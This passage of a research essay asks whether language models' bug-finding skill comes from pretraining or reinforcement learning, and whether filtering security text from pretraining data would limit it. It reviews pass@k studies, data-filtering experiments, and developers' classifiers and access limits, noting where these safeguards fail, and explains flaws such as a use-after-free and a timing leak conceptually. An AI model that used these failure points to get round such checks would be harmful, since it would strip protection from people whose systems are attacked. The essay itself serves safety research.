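The copy that practised pairs could handle chains longer than any it had practised, but its success rate fell quickly as the chains got longer. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time would solve 73% of three-function problems if combining the functions caused no additional errors.

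Before this stage, the model's pass@k on the hard combinations was close to zero, so extra attempts would not have closed the gap. Yuan and colleagues think that Yue and colleagues missed this kind of learning because they averaged over problems that the base models could already mostly solve. Yuan and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion".

The new ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. A model that already knew Countdown's basic steps solved 35% of three-step puzzles after practice only on combining text functions. This gives some support to the idea that coding practice could improve bug-finding, though the model would need to know the basic steps of bug-finding already.

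In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models that practised individual mathematical skills got much better at them but often failed to combine them. Training did not help on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded models for combining skills, and their own model that practised only single functions also failed to combine them.

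*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to answer, because its training did reward combining skills. The models worked on chains of algebra problems in which each result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped greatly if the model had first been trained to imitate some two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. The results may differ from Yuan and colleagues' because they started with shorter chains, where a model sometimes succeeds by chance, giving the algorithm something to reinforce. Llama may also have benefited from its pretraining on a great deal of code, where nested function calls are common.

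### Combination when the model has to write the program

The most relevant 2026 result for code suggests that reinforcement learning draws out what pretraining left. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) gave models before-and-after pictures of coloured grids and asked for a program that turns the first into the second. The programs used a small language with 119 basic operations. None of the models could do this at first, even with 64 attempts per problem.

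Reinforcement learning didn't teach a model to combine two operations when the model had first imitated only one-operation programs. When it had first imitated suitable two-operation programs, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by 2.1 points but made no difference at 256 or more attempts. Performance on programs with three and four operations didn't improve. Ma and Anand presented these results on a workshop poster, ahead of the full paper.

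The main finding is that an example is suitable only if it can't be solved with a single operation. Flipping a picture vertically and then horizontally, for instance, has the same effect as turning it halfway round, which is one operation in the language used, so a model can solve that example without combining anything. With 8-billion-parameter models, examples that allowed such shortcuts gave a pass@64 of 0.6%, while examples that required two operations gave 18.3%. Increasing the number of two-operation examples to 250 raised the score to 33.6%.

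The two composition experiments tested different skills. Yuan and colleagues wrote the combination into the question, and the model had to carry it out. Ma and Anand's models had to discover which operations to combine. Searching for vulnerabilities involves both skills. Following a chosen path through the code is like the first task, because the code shows which function calls which. Working out that the logoff routine and the write request belong together is more like the second, because nothing in the code puts them side by side. If both results hold up, reinforcement learning should help more with following a suspicious path than with thinking of one.

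Researchers can also control a model's training data from the start. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied pretraining, reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage between the two that uses more selective data. Models could handle unusual contexts only if pretraining had included them, but a small amount was enough. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

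Together, these studies suggest that the choice between eliciting skill and adding it is too stark. Reinforcement learning seems able to extend a skill that the model already shows in a simple form, but unable to create one from nothing. The experiments disagree about how much earlier exposure to the skill the model needs.

### Agents that gather information

The tasks so far all ask for a single answer, whereas the bug-finding agents in *CyberGym* and at Anthropic read files, run programs and decide what to do next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended pass@k to this setting with a measure that depends on k, the number of attempts, and T, the number of times the agent can use a tool in each attempt.

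The second number matters when one step depends on the result of another. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to look up who directed the film. An agent allowed one search can't do this properly, no matter how many times it starts again. Following a pointer through a large project is similar because an agent often has to read one function to learn which to open next.

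Zhai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained two copies on the same 200 questions. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert solutions. They tested all three models with 64 attempts and up to five searches in each:

| Test, 100 problems each | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
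|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the dependent searches, the original model did slightly better than the one trained with reinforcement learning when each had one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%, but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues saw the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do.

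The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training had made no difference, the six changed problems would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The mathematics row gives a sense of the noise, since results changed on six problems there even though the total stayed the same. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. The reinforcement learning copy solved nine problems that the imitation copy didn't, and the imitation copy solved one that the reinforcement learning copy didn't. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

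Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is also closer to elicitation than their headline claim is. They find that training shifted the model towards strategies it already used occasionally, and they write that this can work only if the original model contained such strategies. The agent got better at turning what it found into a correct answer, but it didn't learn to chain more searches. In bug-finding, the equivalent would be an agent that opens the same files as before and draws better conclusions from them.

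### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when rewards don't depend on whether their answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards did not improve models from the Llama and Olmo families.

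Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the skill must have been there already. *Spurious Rewards* traces their effect to a limit in GRPO on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the old value, an update can raise a token at 1% only to 1.2%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so nothing restrains its rise, but the lower limit still stops its fall at 72%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, and this uneven limit turns the pushes into a drift towards whatever the model already tended to write.

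One such tendency in Qwen was to answer a mathematics problem by writing a program and working out its result without running it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the researchers, reports that about 65% of answers used code before training and over 90% did after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were also more often right. This habit is a form of execution tracing, and the model had it before the experiment began.

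Other researchers explain the result differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, with Qwen having read the test questions in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes training as switching the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion makes sense for random rewards, but with informative rewards it would count real learning as a leak. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards the limit mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. All three explanations still trace the gain to what the model had before reinforcement learning.

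When a Qwen model gets better at tracing code after training on test-checked tasks, some of the gain may come from a change in habits that any reward would have caused. A control copy trained with random rewards would show how much. This concern applies less to SWE-RL's gains on CRUXEval because its model was a Llama, although that model also differed in size and earlier training from the ones Shao and colleagues tested.

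### Habits that decide whether training works

If reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, two models of similar ability could respond to it very differently. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) attributes such differences to four habits: checking one's work, backing up after a mistake, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired result. Models that already had these habits improved through reinforcement learning. Models that lacked them also improved through it after a small amount of fine-tuning taught them the habits, so the habits seem to be a cause of the improvement.

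That study leaves open whether the same four habits matter for coding, but bug hunters clearly use at least two of them, checking and working backwards. People also show such habits when they explain ordinary bugs. A discussion of why a program prints the wrong total contains a guess, a check and a correction, even if it never mentions an attacker.

### What this means for finding bugs

Premise 3 joins two claims that can come apart: that the skill arises in post-training, and that security text isn't its source. Separating them gives four cases:

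| | Ordinary code and debugging talk contain everything needed | Some of what is needed appears only in security text |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only elicits | The skill forms in pretraining, without security text | The skill forms in pretraining and depends on security text |
| Post-training also combines | Post-training builds the skill from ordinary pieces | Post-training builds the skill, but one piece came from security text |

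Premise 3 as worded is true only in the lower left case. The wider argument also holds in the upper left case, where reinforcement learning adds nothing and the model learned to find flaws from bug fixes, code reviews and programming forums. So even if Yue and colleagues are completely right, premise 3 is false as worded but the wider argument still holds. Which column a case falls in matters more for a pretraining filter than which row.

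The upper left case is plausible for many simple bugs. JetBrains pretrained Mellum 2 on commit messages and code reviews, and a commit that adds a missing length check shows a flaw and its repair side by side. A model that has read thousands of these commits has seen most of what it needs for read_name, even if none of them mentioned security.

The logoff bug in ksmbd illustrates the lower left case. A C textbook explains that a program mustn't use memory after freeing it. Documentation for any threaded program explains that two threads can run in either order, and the SMB specification allows several connections to share a session. The code shows where the logoff routine frees the user object and where another request reads it. A model that has learned to combine facts about where memory is freed, where it is used and what can run at the same time could identify the vulnerability without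 any document describing it.

The composition experiments suggest two conditions for this. First, the practice has to reward combining steps, and tasks that a model can finish with one familiar step don't do that. Repairing bugs is therefore probably better practice than solving contest problems, as it is for tracing. Second, the chain of steps can't be much longer than the ones the model has practised. For Yuan and colleagues' model, each added function cut the success rate by about half, and the logoff bug has at least four links. A low success rate on that bug would therefore be unsurprising, but o3 needed to succeed only once in many runs.

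None of these experiments shows which column describes real models. Anthropic thinks knowledge of old bugs helped Mythos Preview, which suggests that security text contributed in that case. The text may have supplied something the model needed and otherwise lacked. Or it may only have helped the model choose where to look first, in which case the model could have found bugs without it, but more slowly.

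### Measuring pass@k on vulnerabilities

The pass@k experiments above cover mathematics, contest problems, text functions, coloured grids and document searches, and the same curves may not hold for vulnerability discovery. The closest security results do not compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. Heelan's hundred runs of o3 give a success rate for one bug, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the base model behind o3. The gpt-oss study found a small change in pass@12, roughly what one would expect at larger k if reinforcement learning draws out existing skill, but both versions had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

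A direct study would compare an open base model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, testing both at k = 256 on flaws that became public after pretraining ended. This would be harder than a study of mathematics for three reasons.

One difficulty is checking the answers. Given 256 attempts, a model that names a different function each time will eventually name the right one. Requiring an input that crashes the program helps, but fuzzers found the flaws in CyberGym by trying huge numbers of inputs, and an agent could do the same by writing a small fuzzer. Someone would have to read the successful attempts to see whether the model had understood the flaw, as Yue and colleagues did for hard mathematics problems.

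Long tasks also put base models at a disadvantage unrelated to security. Yue and colleagues found that base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers but succeeded with enough attempts. Repeated attempts can make up for these errors when a task needs only a single answer, but a base model that writes a valid command 95% of the time gets through a hundred steps without a mistake in only 0.6% of attempts. It would score near zero even if it understood the code perfectly, and comparing it with the trained model would wrongly suggest that reinforcement learning had taught the trained model to find bugs.

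CyberGym reports a cost of about $2 per attempt at a flaw for a leading model. At that price, having two models each try 200 flaws 256 times per flaw would cost around $200,000. Small open models are much cheaper to run, but they solve so few of these tasks that both curves might stay flat.

Heelan's single-prompt set-up avoids some of these problems, because the model needs no tools and has few chances to break the format. A grader could accept only reports that name the faulty lines and explain how an attacker reaches them. With a few dozen bugs, some needing one step of reasoning and others four, the same data could also show whether reinforcement learning helps more as the chain gets longer. If a base model found the one-step bugs at k = 256 but never the four-step ones, and a trained copy found both, that would be good evidence that coding practice had combined existing skills rather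 than only drawn them out.

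## What follows for filtering pretraining data

Even if reinforcement learning on coding tasks makes a model better at finding vulnerabilities, a pretraining filter could still be worth having, because that training may only work in a model that has read about security. Whether the training would still work after filtering depends on what the filter removes, and a proposal to filter out "cyber" material could mean at least three things.

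### Three filters

A prose filter removes writing about security, such as hacking textbooks and blog posts that explain a class of flaw. A report filter also removes exploit code, vulnerability databases and write-ups of security exercises. A code filter removes all of this plus ordinary low-level code and the commits that fix its bugs. The costs in this table are guesses, not measurements:

| Filter | What coding practice could still build on | Likely cost to ordinary coding |
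|---|---|---|
| Prose filter | All code and bug fixes, plus vulnerability reports, which often explain the flaw | Small. The model may not know why some rules of safe coding exist |
| Report filter | Code, bug fixes, programming textbooks, protocol specifications, debugging discussions | Small to moderate. The model also wouldn't know which old library versions are unsafe |
| Code filter | Mostly code in languages like Python, where the programmer doesn't manage memory | Large. The model would be poor at operating systems, drivers and anything else written in C |

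The code filter would leave reinforcement learning on coding tasks with the least existing skill to build on. The evidence on elicitation suggests that reinforcement learning extends skills a model already shows in a simple form, and a model that has seen hardly any code with pointers has little to extend. But few developers would accept the loss of coding ability. In the discussion thread *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one reader wishes developers would filter out all programming data but concedes that this is unrealistic, because coding ability is one of the main economic reasons these models exist.

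Vulnerability reports are also hard to separate from ordinary code. Kernel developers routinely write "use-after-free" in the title of a commit. Removing the whole commit loses an ordinary bug fix, but keeping it leaves a labelled example of a flaw in the data. A filter could instead delete individual tokens. In experiments on medical text, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that this reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents did, and harmed other abilities less. Deleting a commit's title, though, still leaves the code before and after the fix, which may be the most instructive part.

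### Withholding facts and withholding a skill

Some of the best evidence that filtering works comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they dropped every document that contained at least two specialist biology terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

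They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all four options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, each option scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 25% |

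The filtered model did no better than chance when it couldn't compare the options, a format that gives it fewer clues for guessing. The loss of general knowledge was small and mostly avoidable. When the researchers used a trained classifier to keep harmless documents in the final phase, the MMLU score was 44.82% and the biology scores stayed low.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filter targets. O'Brien, the study's joint first author, writes that the models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one.

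The filter failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well once they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts this way. But every defence failed when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts.

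*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies like writing toxic text. One sample question asks which mutations appeared in a particular flu virus experiment. A model that hasn't read the result can't work it out by reasoning. Execution tracing doesn't fit either category well, but it resembles the general tendencies in that its training material is spread across nearly all code.

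Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit such as checking lengths, but it can't easily teach a model a fact it never read. If bug-finding is mostly a habit of this kind, training on coding tasks can build it even after the pretraining data has been filtered.

Searching source code for flaws also resembles the test in which the models could read the abstract, because the model can read the code. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, whereas flaws in source code aren't labeled. The study therefore doesn't show that a model trained without security text would find bugs. The researchers also never filtered out such text, and even used documents on offensive cybersecurity to teach their classifier what to keep.

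### Which steps need security text

The use-after-free bug that o3 found in ksmbd's logoff code gives a more concrete idea of what each filter would withhold:

| Step in the search | What the model needs | Filter that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to look for this kind of flaw | Its name or a description | Report filter, though Heelan's prompt supplied it |
| See where the code frees the user object and where it reads it | The source code | None |
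| Know that a program mustn't use freed memory | A C textbook | Code filter, if it also covers textbooks |
| See that two connections can share a session | The source code and the protocol's specification | None, unless the filter counts specifications as security text |
| See that the logoff code waits only for its own connection | The source code and general knowledge of threads | Code filter, in part |
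| Judge whether an attacker could do more than cause a crash | How the kernel reuses freed memory and how attackers take advantage of that | Report filter, for the methods of attack |

The case that filtering fails is strong for this bug. A user can name the flaw in a sentence, and a user who doesn't know the name could ask for places where one thread frees something another may still be using.

Filtering may help by making a model worse at the first and last steps of bug-finding, which are deciding what to look for and picking out the serious reports. A model that hasn't learned the names of flaw classes may still recognise a use-after-free but not think to look for one in a large project. Heelan's larger run produced about fifty wrong reports for each right one, so a model that sorted them poorly would be less useful to an attacker with limited time. Carlini and colleagues also thought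 that knowledge of old bugs helped Mythos Preview.

Other flaws depend more on facts from security texts. Suppose a function compares a password with the right one, letter by letter, and stops at the first difference. It gives the correct answer for every input, so tracing its values reveals nothing wrong. But it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right, so an attacker who measures the time can guess the password one letter at a time. A model could work this out, but it would have to recognize that running time can leak information, which people usually learn from security texts. The prose and report filters should therefore withhold more of what a model needs to find this kind of flaw than of what it needs to find a missing length check.

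### The cost of training the skill later

Filtering could also increase the compute needed to train a skill afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for its largest models, meaning roughly that an unfiltered model would reach the same level in the subject with 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. However, medicine relies heavily on facts, so the result may not carry over to bug-finding. The figure also concerns pretraining, so it doesn't measure how much compute reinforcement learning would need to restore a skill.

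With GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. If a filter lowered its success rate on security exercises from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts would fall from about 28% to 1.6%. A developer would then have to try about 17 times as many problems to find the same number that the model can learn from. At low enough success rates, the model would hardly begin to learn.

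However, this burden falls on a developer who trains the model directly on security tasks. A prose or report filter hardly changes how often a model passes the tests for ordinary coding tasks. If practice on those tasks alone produces bug-finding skill, as this section assumes, the filter does little to slow the learning of that skill. To work, the filter would have to remove something the model needs to apply the skill to security.

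Deliberately undoing the filter is also easier in security than in biology. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that getting good training data may be the main obstacle in biology and notes that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. In security, vulnerability databases are public, and a crash detector can grade attempts without an expert. Zhuo and colleagues improved a model on security exercises with only 486 recorded sessions, although that model had gone through normal pretraining.

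### What researchers and developers have said

O'Brien wants to know whether developers can filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming a model's ordinary software engineering skills. He calls this "plausibly difficult" but once thought the same about biology. The question interests him partly because many proposals for controlling untrustworthy AI systems rely on computer security, and a model that knew less about hacking would be easier to contain.

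A reader of his post objects that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from what it already knows, using the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere. This worry seems more serious for code than for biology, because a program's source code contains most of the evidence about its flaws.

Anthropic ran its own filtering experiment, described on its Alignment Science Blog. It scored pretraining documents for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. These results make selective filtering look feasible, but the model kept about two thirds of its lead over guessing. O'Brien's thread also mentions negative results from OpenAI, which are hard to reconcile with the positive ones.

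Developers have said less about filtering security text in particular. According to an April 2026 announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This could mean a pretraining filter, a change in the training tasks or something else.

The UK's AI Security Institute regards the capabilities first seen in Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, filtering pretraining data without limiting those broader gains would leave most of the cause in place.

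### Choosing the training tasks

If the skill arises after pretraining, a developer could try to control it by leaving security out of post-training. Anthropic has done this. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, the company says that it "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic compares them with the more powerful Mythos 5 in the model's system card. OSS-Fuzz here covers about 830 entry points in open-source projects, and the Firefox test starts from known crashes:

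| Model | OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 221 |

The 38.5% crash rate for Opus 4.8 doesn't match the 61.5% that Epoch AI gives. The two figures add up to 100%, so one may be the share of targets where the model failed. Opus 5 did better than either figure.

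Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, so leaving out security tasks evidently didn't impair its ability to find them. This is probably the best evidence from a frontier developer that the skill can grow without targeted practice, although its strength depends on what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. Repairing a memory error in a C program, for example, might not count. The result also doesn't show what a pretraining filter would achieve, because Anthropic doesn't claim that Opus 5 had never read about security.

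Opus 5 was further behind Mythos 5 at exploitation, so the choice of tasks may matter more for that skill. But the two models may also differ in size and other training, and Opus 5 still produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. General strength matters too, since Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also describes as having no targeted cyber training, is significantly weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks.

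OpenAI instead trains separate models for security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find and test vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, leaving this training out of a public model does withhold some security skill, even though the public model is already very capable.

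### Testing during training

Developers can also test for bug-finding skill during training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model and bases its risk assessment on both the final version and the trend. It also gave early snapshots of Opus 5 to the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. Tests like this can catch skills that developers didn't anticipate when they filtered the pretraining data, because they measure what the model can do regardless of how it learned to do it.

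Evaluations only help if they can still measure progress. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its evaluations because the best models score close to the maximum. A test with one attempt per task can also miss a skill that a model still shows only rarely. Even when a developer sees bug-finding improve along with ordinary coding, they can't easily stop one and continue the other.

### Limiting access

Most of the controls that developers now describe are applied after training. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Vetted partners get Mythos 5, and the public gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

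For Opus 5, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second language model, which can block them. The system blocks exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. But it allows anyone to search for flaws in source code, because programmers need this to write safer software. A pretraining data filter that prevented the model from finding vulnerabilities would therefore remove an ability Anthropic now deliberately offers.

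Safeguards of this kind leave the skill in the weights, so anyone who gets past them can use all of it. *Deep Ignorance* argues that filtering is useful even for models that a company keeps on its own servers, because input classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack. It also suggests that a provider could take advantage of the filter's main weakness by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user is asking.

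Two other proposals build access levels into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to give the effect of several separately filtered models from one training run. An 800-million-parameter model learned from a shared core of web text, code and scientific papers, with cybersecurity as one of four separable subjects. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) proposes varying what a single set of weights can do according to the user's privileges.

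Both could spare vetted users the losses that a filter imposes on everyone. But GRAM keeps code in the shared core. If later coding practice builds bug-finding skill from that core, switching off the cybersecurity part would withhold what the model learned from security texts but leave most of the skill, as a report filter would. An 800-million-parameter model is too small to show how well the separation would hold after such practice in a frontier model.

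### The cost to defenders

Bug-finding skill helps maintainers fix flaws as well as helping attackers exploit them. In KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, says that kernel maintainers were already overworked and that Mythos Preview "just makes their lives a lot better". OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and according to Help Net Security, Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. An effective pretraining filter would have deprived defenders of these finds.

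Access limits avoid this for approved defenders but not for other defenders. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own test, the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of higher-risk security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on completed 1.5%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that even the limits within OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

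How much attackers gain from those models is disputed. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE gave eight models the function containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that had been used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight found the flaw, including an open model with only 3.6 billion active parameters. On a harder flaw in OpenBSD, one open model reconstructed the whole attack, while another declared the code safe. AISLE had picked out the right code beforehand, but the test still suggests that limits on the best models can't stop attackers from finding the easier flaws.

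Filtering pretraining data is most useful for open-weight models, because their developers can't screen requests or withdraw copies. But anyone who downloads one can put source code and a description of a flaw in the prompt, or train the model further on coding tasks.

A reader in O'Brien's thread thinks current models favour defenders who make an effort, because models find and patch flaws more easily than they turn them into working exploits. The reader adds that most attacks hit systems nobody is seriously trying to secure. Giving defenders a better bug-finding model would change little for those systems, but a filter that kept any skill from attackers would still help protect them.
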